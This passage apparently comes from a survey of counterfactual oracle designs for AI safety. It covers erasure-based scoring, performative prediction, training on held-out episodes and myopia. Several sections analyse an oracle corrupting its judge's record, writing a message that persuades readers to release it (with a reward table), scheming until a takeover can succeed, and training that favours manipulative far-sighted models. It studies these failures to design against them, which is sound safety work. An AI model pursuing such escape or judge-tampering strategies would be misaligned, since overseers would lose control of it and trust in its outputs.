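In "Debate prep", also by Wei Dai, the oracle predicts the transcript of a coming debate, the candidate prepares using the prediction, and the campaign asks again until the oracle consistently predicts a win. Each new prediction takes the latest preparation into account. After an erasure, the campaign must stop asking and let the debate go ahead, so that the judge can compare the real transcript with the hidden prediction. With twenty questions and a 1% chance of erasure each time, the campaign has an 18% chance of having to stop early. No one in the thread objected to the method.

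### One entry from question to reward

The entry about the best future posts shows what a group would have to decide before using any of these ideas. Suppose forty researchers share a private forum.

1. **Outcome.** They ask for the post published in April that will have the most votes at noon on 7 May, with a limit of 1,500 words.
2. **Deadline.** The episode opens on 1 April and closes at that time on 7 May, 36 days later.
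3. **Commitment.** If E occurs, they will write and vote as they normally would, and nobody will ask any oracle about April's posts until the episode closes.
4. **Draw.** The oracle answers, the machine stores the text, and a random generator decides on erasure with a chance of 1%.
5. **Usual case.** The machine records a reward of zero and shuts the oracle down, and the researchers read the predicted post on 1 April.
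6. **Erased case.** The judge waits until 7 May, fetches the winning post, records its similarity to the stored text as a number from 0 to 1, and ends the episode.

If the group asks one question a month, an erasure will happen about once every eight years. The group would need a larger ε, or many similar questions, to find out whether the oracle predicts well.

Step 6 is the hardest to get right. Wei Dai left the similarity measure to an unspecified machine-learning model and warned that the oracle might write text that attacks that model, in which case the designers would need a simpler measure. One common method is to have a model convert each text into a vector of length 1 and take the dot product of the two vectors. Texts on the same subject score near 1 and unrelated texts near 0.

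This measure can go wrong even if nothing attacks it. Suppose the winning post will be about one of three unrelated subjects, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and that a good prediction scores 1 if it is about the winning subject and 0 otherwise. A complete post on the most likely subject has an expected score of 0.4. A vague text that mixes all three subjects in proportion to their probabilities scores 0.69 if the first subject wins and 0.51 if either of the others wins, for an expected score of 0.58. The oracle will therefore write the vague text, even though no researcher would have written it and it may contain no useful idea.

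The designer could reward only similarity scores above 0.9, so that the vague text gets no reward. But predicted posts would seldom score that high, so the oracle would hardly ever be rewarded. The threshold also doesn't stop an oracle from exploiting errors in the model. If the model happened to give some meaningless string of characters a score of 0.95 against every post, the string would have a higher expected score than any honest prediction, and the researchers would read it in 99 episodes out of 100. They would notice a page of nonsense, but a readable post with a few strange phrases added to raise its score would be harder to spot.

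A better method is to have the oracle give a probability to each possible text, as another contestant suggested for messages to the past. The judge rewards it with the logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually won. The judge only has to look up one number, so there is no similarity model to fool. This is a proper scoring rule. In the example, honest probabilities have an expected score of −1.09, while giving 98% to the first subject and 1% to each of the others scores −2.77. The machine then draws one text at random according to these probabilities and shows it to the researchers. They get a complete post instead of a mixture, though its subject will match the real winner's only about one time in three.

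## Using an answer about a world in which it was not read

If researchers read on April 1 the post that a counterfactual oracle predicts will win that month's vote, they will not spend April writing it. Another post will win, so the forecast will be false, although it will have saved them weeks of work. In *Contest*, Armstrong warned that a counterfactual oracle's answer might not mean anything real to its users because it is "about another world, that we don't inhabit". How much this matters depends on how much reading the answer changes the outcome.

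### From earthquakes to elections

A counterfactual oracle reports c, the expected outcome if nobody reads its forecast. Let f(o) be the expected outcome after people read a forecast of o. When people read c, the answer is therefore off by f(c) − c on average. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) credits the economists Grunberg and Modigliani with distinguishing, in 1954, private predictions, which cannot affect events, from public ones, which can. A counterfactual oracle makes a private prediction, but it becomes public the 99 times in 100 that users read it.

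Suppose an oracle forecasts that an earthquake will strike a city at 4 a.m. on 12 March and kill 2,000 people. Reading the forecast doesn't change when the earthquake strikes, so the time is right in either world. But if people read it and the city evacuates, perhaps 50 die. The mayor still wants the figure of 2,000, because it tells her how many people would die if the city did nothing. A forecast of 50 might persuade her that there was no need to evacuate, and then 2,000 people would die. However, the oracle's answer would mislead a hospital preparing beds for the day of the evacuation, which needs the smaller figure.

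The error in a share price forecast depends on who reads it. A sample entry in *Contest* is a question about Google's share price in a month, and Armstrong suggested that the answer would show the company's true value. If only one trader reads the forecast and buys a few shares, the price barely moves and the forecast stays roughly right. If the operators publish it, investors trade on it immediately, and the price in a month depends partly on how much they trust the oracle. Rubi and Johannes note in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that if people trust an oracle enough, either a forecast of rising prices or a forecast of falling prices can come true.

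In a close election, a forecast can change the winner by influencing only a few voters. Suppose the oracle forecasts that a candidate will win a two-way race with 50.4% of the vote. If 2% of her supporters read this and stay at home, her share falls to 49.9% and she loses. The forecast is wrong by only half a percentage point, but it gives the wrong winner. Other voters might decide to back the expected winner, so nobody can correct the forecast without knowing which effect is stronger.

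### Twenty-six fictional companies

Armstrong and O'Rorke's 2017 paper includes a small experiment in which the effect of reading has an exact size. They invented 26 companies and trained a neural network to predict their profits. The network had one hidden layer of 128 units, meaning 128 simple computing elements between its input and its output. Only erased episodes contributed to its training, and in those a company's profit was its unread profit c. In read episodes the profit was

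0.7c + 0.6o,

where o is the network's prediction. A higher forecast therefore led to a higher profit, as it might if investors put money into companies with good prospects.

For a company with c = 6, the network learns to answer 6, because that is the company's only profit in the training data. When people read that answer, the profit is 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A published forecast o is accurate only if o = 0.7c + 0.6o, which gives o = 1.75c, or 10.5 for this company.

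The squared error in a read episode is (1.3c − c)², or 0.09c². If the unread profits are the whole numbers from 0 to 25, the average of c² is 212.5, so the average squared error in read episodes should settle near 19.1, equivalent to missing by about 4.4 every time. In erased episodes the error should fall towards zero. More training cannot reduce the error in read episodes, because it comes from the readers' response and the network learns nothing from those episodes. If the network had learned from every episode, with 1% of them erased, its prediction for the company with c = 6 would have settled at about 10.4.

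The experiment illustrates that learning from erased episodes leads to the unread profit. It does not test safety, because a network that learns 26 numbers cannot reason about its readers. Armstrong and O'Rorke also chose the 0.7 and the 0.6, so the result does not show how large the effect would be for real companies.

Participants in *Problems with counterfactual oracles* disagreed about how large the accidental effects of reading an answer are likely to be. One argued that the oracle is outside its training conditions when people read its answers, so its predictions can become arbitrarily wrong. Another hoped the effects would be small, because the oracle is not looking for forecasts that confirm themselves. In the company experiment, the accidental effect is 30% of the profit. Operators can measure the actual effect because randomly erasing answers also serves as a randomised trial of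 publishing them. A well-trained oracle is right on average in erased episodes, so its average error in read episodes measures how much reading changes the outcome. For the 26 companies, the forecasts would be too low by 3.75 on average.

### Correcting the forecast

An analyst who knows the formula can multiply the oracle's 6 by 1.3 and expect a profit of 7.8. This is correct only if the public sees the 6 but never the 7.8. If she publishes 7.8, the profit becomes 8.88, and if she corrects and publishes again, it becomes 9.53. With further corrections, the figures approach 10.5. Because each published figure changes the profit, she has to decide which number the public will see before she can work out what will happen.

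If nobody knows the formula, a second counterfactual oracle could supply the correction. Once people have read the first oracle's forecast of 6, its episode is over, and the operators can ask the second oracle what the profit will be now that the public has seen that forecast. If an erasure hides the second answer, the public has still seen the first, and the profit is 7.8. The second oracle therefore does best by answering 7.8, which is accurate as long as whoever receives it keeps it private.

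The contestant sandfort suggested something similar for investors, using the time-delayed oracle described earlier. One oracle forecasts a series of share prices, and the users invest based on those forecasts. Their trades gradually make the remaining forecasts less accurate. The delayed oracle predicts when the users would judge the forecasts too inaccurate to use, and a machine alerts them at that time. In the delayed oracle's erased episodes, the users still trade on the price forecasts, so its answer accounts for the effect of their trades. After an alert, they can discard the remaining forecasts or ask again.

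### Whether erased episodes are ordinary

Because the draw is random, events before it don't differ systematically between read and erased episodes. After an erasure, people know they have no answer and may act on that. Rubi and Johannes expect operators to ask again, perhaps rephrasing the question, which causes the kind of leak described earlier. Armstrong's sample question about Google assumes that the programmers ask no oracle about the price for a month, which rules this out. But users can still hire analysts, postpone a decision or sell their shares, and the forecast describes a world in which they do so.

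Insurance against erasure can add another difference. If a company takes out a policy that pays £1 million if E occurs, and then asks the oracle to predict the company's profit next year, the forecast will include the payout. One contestant proposed buying enough insurance to influence even global physics experiments. A forecast made under such a policy would describe a world in which the users had suddenly become very powerful.

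Erased episodes may also become more unusual as people come to rely on the oracle. In the petrol example, the chance of a shortage in a week without a forecast was 30%. After years of weekly forecasts, drivers might take a missing forecast as a bad sign and fill their tanks. If this raised the chance of a shortage in such a week to 50%, the oracle would forecast 50% every week, including weeks when the forecast was published and drivers were not reacting to a missing one.

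Rubi and Johannes consider having the oracle describe a different world. This could be a world where the oracle does not exist, but people there would want to build one and ask it. It could also be a world where nobody can build an oracle, but that world would be very unlike the real one. They think the forecast might still contain useful research on AI safety, but not good policies for delaying advanced AI. No random draw could produce such a world for the judge to measure. It would also be hard to decide what counts as an oracle, since asset bubbles show that people can produce self-fulfilling forecasts without any machine.

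Their third option is to assume that a simpler oracle replaces the original one. Operators could create this situation by releasing a plain statistical forecast whenever E occurs. For the company with c = 6, suppose the substitute forecast is last year's profit of 5. The profit in an erased episode is then 4.2 + 3 = 7.2, which the oracle learns to report. When people read 7.2, the profit is 8.52, so the error falls from 1.8 to 1.32. Drivers in the petrol town would no longer go a week without a forecast, but people would sometimes act on a poorer one, perhaps without knowing it. Rubi and Johannes warn that the oracle must have no control over the choice of substitute.

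### Forecasts that account for their readers

A separate line of research tries to make forecasts accurate after people have acted on them. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In one of their examples, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the field's aim as finding algorithms whose models work well on the data those models bring about.

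Let θ be a model's parameters and 𝒟(θ) the distribution of data that results when people use the model. Let ℓ(z; θ) be the model's loss, or penalty for error, on a data point z. Perdomo and colleagues define the performative risk as

PR(θ) = 𝔼[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from 𝒟(θ).

A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest loss of any model on the data that its own use produces. Retraining a stable model on those data would leave it unchanged. For a single published probability, a stable forecast is a fixed point, and an optimal forecast is the one a score-maximising oracle would choose.

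In their biased-coin example, the stable and optimal forecasts differ. The forecaster sees a feature x, which is 1 or −1, and gives heads a probability of ½ + θx. The real probability is ½ + μx + sθx, where μ is the coin's own bias and s measures how strongly the forecast affects the toss. If nobody reads the forecast, the best θ is μ. The stable θ is μ/(1 − s), and the optimal θ is μ/(1 − 2s). The table uses μ = s = 0.2 and x = 1.

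| Forecaster | Published chance of heads | Real chance after publication | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Performatively stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Performatively optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The optimal forecast has the best score, but it is further from the truth than the counterfactual forecast. It scores better because it makes the coin more lopsided, which makes the toss easier to predict.

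Repeated retraining moves the forecast from 70% to 74%, then 74.8%, and so on towards the stable forecast of 75%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount) and small changes in the model cause small enough changes in the data. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. For instance, if each extra unit of forecast had raised profit by 1.1 instead of 0.6, retraining would have taken the forecast for the company with c = 6 from 6 to 10.8 to 16.1, and it would have kept rising.

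A stable model can also perform badly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases where stable models are arbitrarily worse than the best available model, and where retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) adds that some retraining methods may implicitly favour models that lead to less variable data.

Other researchers have tried to change the reward instead. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that strictly proper scoring rules fail to deter experts from manipulating yes-or-no events, and gives a simple class of rules that removes the incentive. As described earlier, Oesterheld and colleagues showed that a designer can keep the best forecast close to the truth when there are two possible outcomes, but not when there are three or more.

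*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) replaces the usual scores with a penalty that is an unbiased estimate of the distance between the forecast and the real probabilities. For example, suppose a newspaper publishes the same chance p of a run on two similar banks, whose depositors respond independently. Let y₁ and y₂ be 1 if the respective bank has a run and 0 if not. The product (p − y₁)(p − y₂) then averages (p − q)², where q is the real chance of a run after publication. In the earlier bank example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all have an average penalty of zero, and announcing a certain run has a penalty of about 0.003. The forecaster no longer gains by making the outcome predictable, but its penalty is the same in the calm world as in the one where nine banks in ten fail.

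### The price of each approach

The counterfactual design does not reward accuracy about the world in which people read the answer. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that readers cannot draw useful conclusions from a forecast if nothing limits the gap between it and the outcome that follows. This objection is strong for share prices but weak for earthquakes. The design also withholds some answers that people need. If reading the earthquake warning saves 1,950 lives, a 1% chance of erasing it means an average of 19.5 more deaths per such earthquake.

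Performative prediction doesn't require hiding any answers and can learn from every outcome, but it no longer separates the forecaster's success from its influence. In the company example, the forecast of 10.5 is accurate only because publishing it adds 4.5 to the profit. A forecaster that maximises its score may choose among possible futures to improve that score. With retraining, the future depends on where the process started. These drawbacks may be acceptable for a simple model that predicts traffic. They are much more serious for a system that can work out how to persuade people, and Oesterheld and colleagues say that such a system should ideally not think about how to influence the world at all. They suggest limiting forecasters that report fixed points to questions with a single, desirable fixed point.

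### Forecasting the result of each reaction

Some questions allow a forecast that is accurate whether or not people read it. Reading a forecast usually changes the outcome by changing what people do, so the oracle can forecast the outcome of each action they might take. In a Covid-19 example from Boeken and colleagues, a government imposes social distancing if the forecast chance of many cases is above one half, and many cases occur if and only if it does not impose distancing. No single forecast can be right, because a high one leads to few cases and a low one to many. A pair of forecasts, "many cases without distancing, few with it", is right whichever policy the government picks. Climate scientists similarly forecast temperatures for several pollution scenarios.

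Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules don't guarantee honest forecasts for both policies, since the forecasts can affect which policy the government adopts. Suppose an outbreak is certain without distancing and has a 30% chance with it. The score is 1 − (F − o)², where F is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the outbreak happens and 0 if it doesn't. Honest forecasts of 100% and 30% lead the government to impose distancing, for an expected score of 0.79. If the forecaster instead reports 99% without distancing and 100% with it, the government does nothing, so the outbreak happens, the score is 0.9999 and the false forecast for distancing is never tested.

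A counterfactual oracle has no such incentive if the operators choose the policy at random after an erasure, as with the hospital's coin toss. The forecasts then cannot influence the choice, so the oracle scores best by making each one accurate for its own policy. The forecasts also remain accurate when people read them, provided that reading affects the outcome only through the choice of policy. But if the oracle forecasts a 70% chance of recovery with the drug and this good news makes the patient more likely to keep taking it, the real chance will be higher than 70%.

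## Training on randomly held-out episodes

The calculations so far have assumed an oracle that maximises its reward. In practice, engineers would have to train a model and then find out whether it had learned to do so. Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes the design in machine learning terms. The reward becomes a loss, a penalty that training is meant to reduce, and the true value of F becomes a label, the correct answer to the question. The model learns from an episode only if E occurs; otherwise, people read its answer.

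### Labels instead of scores

Wei Dai's post recommends supervised learning, in which a program compares the model's answer with a label, over reinforcement learning, in which the model receives only a score. Suppose the model forecasts a profit of 6 and the company makes 8. Under squared error, a reinforcement learner scores −4. It would have scored the same if the company had made 4, so it has to try other forecasts to find out whether to raise or lower its forecast. A supervised learner is given the label, 8, and raises its forecast. Supervision protects against manipulation only if the answer cannot influence the label, so an erased answer stays hidden until the judge has scored it.

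In *Problems with counterfactual oracles*, Michaël Trazzi worried that the oracle might escape by accident. An oracle that learns from rare rewards mostly tries random answers at first, and it might stumble on a message that persuades its reader to release it. People would read that message 99 times in 100. A commenter replied that nothing pushes the oracle towards such messages, so the chance is infinitesimal. That is right for random text. There are about 10¹⁴³ strings of 100 characters made from 26 letters and a space, so even if a billion billion of them would persuade a reader, the chance of hitting one at random would be about one in 10¹²⁵. The reply is weaker for a model that has already learned from human writing, because its first answers are fluent and could be persuasive. But a supervised learner doesn't need to experiment with strange answers.

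Trazzi also objected to giving the oracle zero reward in episodes where its answer is read. The oracle would collect thousands of examples that pair a sensible answer with zero reward, and Trazzi thought these could stop it from learning the right thing. Someone suggested leaving those episodes out of training, and Trazzi agreed that this would solve the problem. According to Trazzi, Armstrong thought that zero rewards were equivalent to leaving the episodes out, or would at worst slow learning.

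The petrol example shows how large the slowdown can be. Suppose a learner tries forecasts of 30% and 80% equally often. If it counts only erased episodes, it needs about seven per forecast before the gap between their average scores, 0.79 and 0.54, is twice its typical random error. If it also counts a zero for every read episode, it needs about 65 erased episodes per forecast. At an erasure rate of 1%, that means 6,500 questions per forecast instead of 700. With enough episodes, the learner still reaches the right answer, but discarding the zeros has no downside and makes learning about nine times faster.

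### The training loop

1. The engineers start with a model trained on past questions, and fix ε before any new question arrives.
2. A question arrives. The program saves a copy of everything the model sees, and the model answers.
3. The program stores the answer and makes the random draw.
4. If E does not occur, people read the answer. The program keeps the outcome of that question out of the training data.
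5. If E occurs, nobody reads the answer. People carry on without it, and a process with no access to the answer records F at the end of the episode.
6. The judge computes the loss, say (F − o)². The training program treats F as a constant and adjusts the model's parameters slightly, so that the saved inputs would now produce an answer closer to F.
7. The program deletes the stored answer, and the updated model takes the next question.

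Using the outcomes from step 4 to make up for a shortage of data would bring back the drift towards a fixed point described earlier. The saved copy in step 2 keeps the model from seeing later news during training. If a question takes a year to resolve, the parameters will have changed many times before the label arrives, and the program will have to run the current model on the old question. If the model could see news from that year, it would learn to rely on information that it won't have when it answers new questions.

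Trazzi doubted that any of this was new, because a team could train the model in a sandbox and then freeze it before anyone used it. A commenter agreed that combining this with continued learning probably wasn't original. The commenter thought the original part was the rule that if the model will learn from an answer, nobody sees that answer until the episode is over. Trazzi accepted that description.

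### Christiano's guarantee

The argument against freezing the model comes from Christiano's essay *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. Developers normally collect and label data, train a system and deploy it. The system can then fail because the world changes or because the training data contained a coincidental pattern that new cases don't share. Developers can reduce both problems by labelling new data while people use the system and by making the training cases as similar as possible to the real ones. Christiano takes this approach to its limit with counterfactual oversight, in which people label a random subset of the cases the system handles, chosen after it has made its decision on them. If the system cannot predict which cases will be chosen, the labelled cases cannot differ noticeably from the rest. Christiano calls this a formal guarantee and concludes that a system that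 behaves well on the labelled cases must also behave well on the others.

Christiano had in mind a system that does what it predicts a person would have told it to do, and whose decisions are occasionally checked against a real person's. Wei Dai describes this as a counterfactual oracle used to imitate people, where the imitation supervises a larger AI system.

To state the guarantee exactly, let B be any property of a question and the model's answer, such as the answer containing a threat. The draw is independent of both, so

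P(B | E) = P(B | not E).

This covers only what happens up to the moment of the answer, so a model that forecasts share prices well in erased episodes can still be wrong when people read its forecasts and trade on them. The gap is smaller in Christiano's case, because a person who judges without seeing the system's decision will reach the same verdict whether or not the decision takes effect.

The guarantee also covers only the rate of failures, and a single failure may be enough for a disaster. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 would be disastrous if anybody read it. When such an answer comes up, there is a 1% chance that it is erased before anyone reads it. If answers of this kind recur, people will read 99 of them on average before one reaches the training data. A run of labels without failures is also weak evidence of safety. If 100 labels reveal no failures, the true failure rate could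 still be as high as 3% at the usual 95% confidence level, which would mean about 300 bad answers among the 9,900 that people read. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 labels without a failure, or three million questions at an erasure rate of 1%.

The guarantee also doesn't help much early in training, when the model may do equally badly in both kinds of episode. Wei Dai warned that an oracle built with 2019 techniques might perform very badly, "possibly in a malign way", while it was still adjusting to new conditions.

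Christiano did not expect developers to need such a strict method in most cases, and said he would be surprised if they ever really needed a cryptographic random number generator to choose their training data. He thought the method showed that changing conditions and coincidental patterns need not make supervised learning fail in very powerful systems, since even in the extreme case there is a remedy that adds fairly little overhead. He had previously expected that training with human judgements could give such a system useful hints but could not define correct behaviour for it. Counterfactual oversight largely removed that doubt, though he thought many closely related problems remained open.

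### The price of a label

At an erasure rate of 1%, 10,000 questions produce about 100 labels. For yes-or-no questions with a true probability near 30%, the average of 100 outcomes has a typical error of 4.6 percentage points. The engineers could therefore barely detect a five-point overestimate in the model's forecasts.

The labels may also arrive late. Suppose users ask 10,000 questions a year and each takes a year to resolve. When the first label arrives, a year after release, people will have read about 9,900 answers from a model that has not been trained since. If a tax reform then changes how company profits behave, the labels that arrive over the following year will be for questions asked before the reform and will reflect only part of its effect.

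Raising ε produces more labels but hides more answers. A simple model shows the trade-off. Let N be the number of questions and m the number of labels at which the answers become just good enough to be worth reading. Suppose that an answer from a model with n labels is worth 1 − m/n, where a perfect answer is worth 1. With n = εN, the total value of the answers that people read is

(1 − ε)N · (1 − m/(εN)),

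which is highest at ε = √(m/N). For m = 25 and N = 10,000, the best rate is 5%.

| Erasure rate | Labels | Answers people read | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 9,900 | 7,425 |
| 5% | 500 | 9,500 | 9,025 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 8,000 | 7,900 |

With a million questions, the best rate falls to 0.5%, which still gives 5,000 labels. The model leaves out delays and assumes that hiding an answer loses no more than the answer's usual value, so it would be a poor guide for earthquake warnings.

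The rate can also differ between kinds of question. Suppose the engineers erase 1% of the answers to 9,000 routine questions and 10% of the answers to 1,000 important ones. They get 90 routine labels and 100 important ones, so important questions make up over half of the training data but only a tenth of the questions. To correct this, the training program divides each loss by the erasure rate, which gives routine labels a weight of 100 and important ones a weight of 10. The weighted totals are then 9,000 and 1,000, matching the original numbers of questions. The unequal weights add noise, so the 190 labels estimate the model's average loss over all questions about as precisely as 110 equally weighted ones would.

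Engineers might also want to test surprising answers more often than dull ones. The chance of erasure would then depend on the answer, the fault that made the oracle in an earlier example forecast a petrol shortage at 80%. Weighting removes the incentive if the engineers know the rate ε(o) for each answer and it is never zero, because

𝔼[I_E · S(F, o) / ε(o) | o] = 𝔼[S(F, o) | E].

When the reward is divided by the chance of erasure, an answer of 80% with a 2% chance of erasure has an expected reward of 0.54, and the honest answer of 30% with a 1% chance has 0.79. This correction works only if the engineers chose how the chance of erasure depends on the answer. If a flaw in the machinery causes the dependence, they don't know what to divide by.

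Starting from a pretrained model also reduces the number of labels needed, since the erased episodes only have to correct an already competent forecaster. Christiano expects that a sophisticated learner using both labelled and unlabelled cases would need about as much data under counterfactual oversight as a learner with no labels at all. An oracle's unlabelled cases are the questions from read episodes. The model can safely train on those questions as long as it doesn't train on their outcomes.

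### Different aims behind the same answers

Rubi and Johannes point out that many policies can minimise the loss on historical data and then behave differently on new questions. For example, one oracle might predict what will really happen, and another what would happen in some counterfactual world. Historical data on the fictional company from the earlier experiment would contain only the profit of 6 that it makes when no one reads a prediction, so both oracles would learn to answer 6. After release, the oracle that predicts the real world would account for its readers' effect on the profit and answer 10.5.

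Random erasure can distinguish these two oracles. In an erased episode the profit is 6, so the answer of 10.5 has a loss of 20.25 and the answer of 6 has no loss. Training therefore pushes the model towards the counterfactual answer, which it could not do with historical data alone. But if reading changes the outcome of only one question in fifty, 10,000 questions will produce only about two labels that distinguish the oracles.

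Some differences in aim, such as whether a model aims to attack the judge, produce no evidence at all. Turner raised the possibility of such attacks in the exchange described earlier, and Christiano answered that gradient descent won't optimise for them. This is because, with a squared loss, the update is proportional to o − F. If the model corrupts the judge's record so that F appears to equal o, the update is zero, and training neither strengthens nor weakens whatever caused the attack. A reinforcement learner would instead receive a high score for the attack, and training would strengthen that behaviour.

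Christiano conceded that a model that gives itself zero loss will stop being updated, but added that the same is true of a model that interferes with its training in another way or copies itself to another machine. He therefore regarded attacks on the judge as a matter of *inner alignment*, the problem of making training produce a model that pursues the objective it was trained on. He found it hard to see how anyone could study such attacks separately from inner alignment.

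In that exchange, Wei Dai ended up wanting a model that forecasts accurately and treats the outcome as something it can't influence. The table compares this model with two others on the petrol question, where the chance of a shortage is 30% if nobody reads the forecast.

| What the model pursues | Answer if it finds no way to cheat | If it could secretly control the petrol supply | If it could corrupt the judge |
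|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, with the outcome taken as given | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| The smallest true error | 30% | Forces the outcome it has forecast | 30% |
| The smallest loss on the judge's record | 30% | Forces the outcome it has forecast | Records a loss of zero |

As long as the models find no way to cheat, all three have the same loss on every label, so no number of labels gives the engineers a reason to prefer one of these explanations of the model's behaviour to another.

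Evan Hubinger, who entered the contest as evhub, explained in the same discussion that training could produce a model with the wrong aim without rewarding that aim, because such models might be simpler or easier for training to find. His example was a model that cares about later episodes. Wei Dai argued that gradient descent would remove that aim, but concluded that inner alignment can fail in so many ways that researchers should probably try to solve it in general rather than block each failure separately.

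Researchers disagree about how likely ordinary training is to produce the second or third model in the table. Some argue that a predictor able to handle hard questions makes thousands of small choices about what to compute and attend to, and that training has tuned all of them to reduce the loss. If the predictor became capable enough to take over the judge, they argue, it would use that ability to reduce the loss too. Others reply that the ability to plan a takeover would have to develop gradually. A clumsy planner would sometimes give up accuracy for a scheme that failed, and gradient descent would weaken the planning each time.

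Erased episodes strengthen the reply in one respect, because the model cannot tell which answers will be used for training and is penalized for any scheme it tries in an erased episode. But only one attempt in a hundred reaches the training data, so the reply is much more convincing for a model that makes many clumsy attempts than for one that waits until it can succeed. If a model that waits had an unrelated goal and a message that would persuade its reader to release it, it would succeed 99 times in 100.

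### Imperfect copies of people

Wei Dai's post raises another problem, which remains even if the model is honestly trying to predict. Many of the most useful questions for a counterfactual oracle are about what people would have written or decided. If the oracle cannot predict those people exactly, its approximation might describe an agent that resembles a human but has different values. Wei Dai called this the problem of safe approximation and left it open.

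An ordinary loss function makes the problem worse by treating all mistakes alike. Suppose an oracle predicts a committee's recommendations and a machine carries them out, as in Wei Dai's contest entry "Superintelligent Agents". One model gets 900 of 1,000 recommendations right, with its mistakes scattered over minor matters such as meeting dates. Another gets 950 right, but all 50 of its mistakes favour lower costs over safety. If the judge only counts mistakes, training will favour the second model, although most people would much prefer the first.

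The erased episodes may not reveal the pattern either. At an erasure rate of 1%, there is a 60% chance that none of the 50 dangerous mistakes falls in an erased episode, where the committee makes its own recommendation. If the committee can recognise in advance which questions set cost against safety, it can raise the rate for those questions to 10%, and the chance of missing all 50 mistakes falls to about 0.5%. If there are 200 such questions, the committee would then have to decide about 20 of them itself instead of about two. It would also need to penalise these mistakes more heavily than wrong dates, so it would have to decide beforehand which of its values matter most.

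## Keeping the oracle's aims inside one episode

A counterfactual oracle earns no reward in the current episode if people read its answer. But the same model may answer another question next week, and this week's answer, if read, can change the world in which the judge scores the next one. Erasing the later answer does not undo that influence. The design therefore also requires *myopia*, meaning that the oracle optimizes only for the current episode's reward.

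### How a read answer can make the next question easier

In the petrol town, the chance of a shortage is 30% in an ordinary week when nobody reads a forecast, and the score is 1 − (F − o)². Suppose that people who read a forecast of 60% or more panic and drain the stations, which raises the chance of a shortage the following week to 98%, even if nobody reads that week's forecast. A near-certain shortage is easy to predict, so an honest forecast for the following week has an expected score of 0.98 instead of 0.79.

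The table gives the expected rewards when the erasure chance is 1%. In the last row, the oracle writes a message that persuades its reader to release it, and then makes the judge record a score of 1 next week.

| Answer this week | Reward this week | Reward next week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.0079 | 0.0079 | 0.0158 |
| 60% | 0.0070 | 0.0098 | 0.0168 |
| Message that leads to release | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

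A myopic oracle considers only this week's reward and answers 30%. An oracle that adds up both weeks prefers 60% to 30%, even if it gives next week's reward half the weight of this week's. The release message earns a higher weighted total than the honest forecast even if next week's reward has only 1% of the weight.

The false alarm increases the oracle's reward because it makes next week more predictable. It would increase the reward just as much if the town responded by stockpiling fuel, cutting the chance of a shortage to 2%.

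Armstrong and O'Rourke state that rewards must be episodic only for the low-bandwidth oracle, but the counterfactual oracle needs episodic rewards just as much. If the next oracle is another run of the same model, shutting down the current one doesn't stop it from caring about its successor's reward.

Even a myopic oracle can influence later episodes by accident. Suppose a false rumour starts the panic. The accurate forecast for the following week is 98%, people read it and panic again, and so the accurate forecast for the week after is also 98%. The oracle has no reason to prefer this outcome, but its forecasts keep the panic going until an erasure interrupts it, after 100 weeks on average.

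### What the training process rewards

An oracle could acquire far-sighted aims because its training rewards influence on later episodes. To help check for this, Carlsmith (2023) distinguishes two kinds of episode in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training in order to gain power later. The *intuitive episode* is the unit that designers choose to treat as an episode. The *incentivized episode* is the period over which training directly penalises a model for failing to look ahead. If training runs from January to July, the incentivized episode can last at most six months, because later consequences cannot have affected the model's parameters, and it may be much shorter. For a counterfactual oracle, the intuitive episode is a single question, and the designers have to find out whether the incentivized episode is longer.

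Carlsmith imagines an agent that can either take 1 point each day or give 10 points to the next day's agent. If training adjusts the agent using only each day's reward, it learns to take the point. But suppose the developers run many agents for 30 days and keep the one with the highest total. An agent that always takes the point ends with 30 points, and one that always gives ends with 290, so the developers keep the one that gives. The developers could call a day an episode under either procedure, even though the second favors agents that give up points today so that there are more points later.

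The supervised training described earlier behaves like the daily adjustment. It adjusts only the erased forecast, not the previous week's answer, which people read, so a false alarm gets no credit for making the next question easier. If an alarm itself is erased, training moves the forecast from 60% towards 30% on average.

In the comments on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Ofer described an algorithm that favours far-sighted models even though it checks only the current episode. If a model fails in an episode, the algorithm replaces all its parameters with random ones, and otherwise it leaves the model unchanged. Ofer expected that a long enough run would produce a model that succeeds in every future episode, if such a model exists.

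For example, suppose an honest model succeeds in 90% of episodes, and a model that uses its answers to make later questions easier succeeds in 99%. The honest model lasts 10 episodes on average and the manipulative one lasts 100. Even if the random draws produce honest models ten times as often, a manipulative model will be in place half the time.

A reply pointed out that gradient descent should behave differently, because the gradient for a single episode leads away from parameters that do worse in that episode to do better later. Ofer agreed and limited the claim to evolutionary algorithms, which copy and vary the most successful models.

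Another commenter said that Ofer's algorithm was not really episodic, since in effect it optimises total performance. The algorithm uses only the latest result, which raised the question of how a designer could tell. The commenter suggested asking whether the algorithm makes policies with a certain property more likely to emerge. A model must do well in later episodes to survive for long under Ofer's rule, so the rule favours models that help themselves do well later. The commenter said there are arguments that most algorithms in common use at least roughly converge on maximising the reward of each episode, but knew of no mechanical test, so a designer has to check the argument for each algorithm.

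### The 2020 experiments

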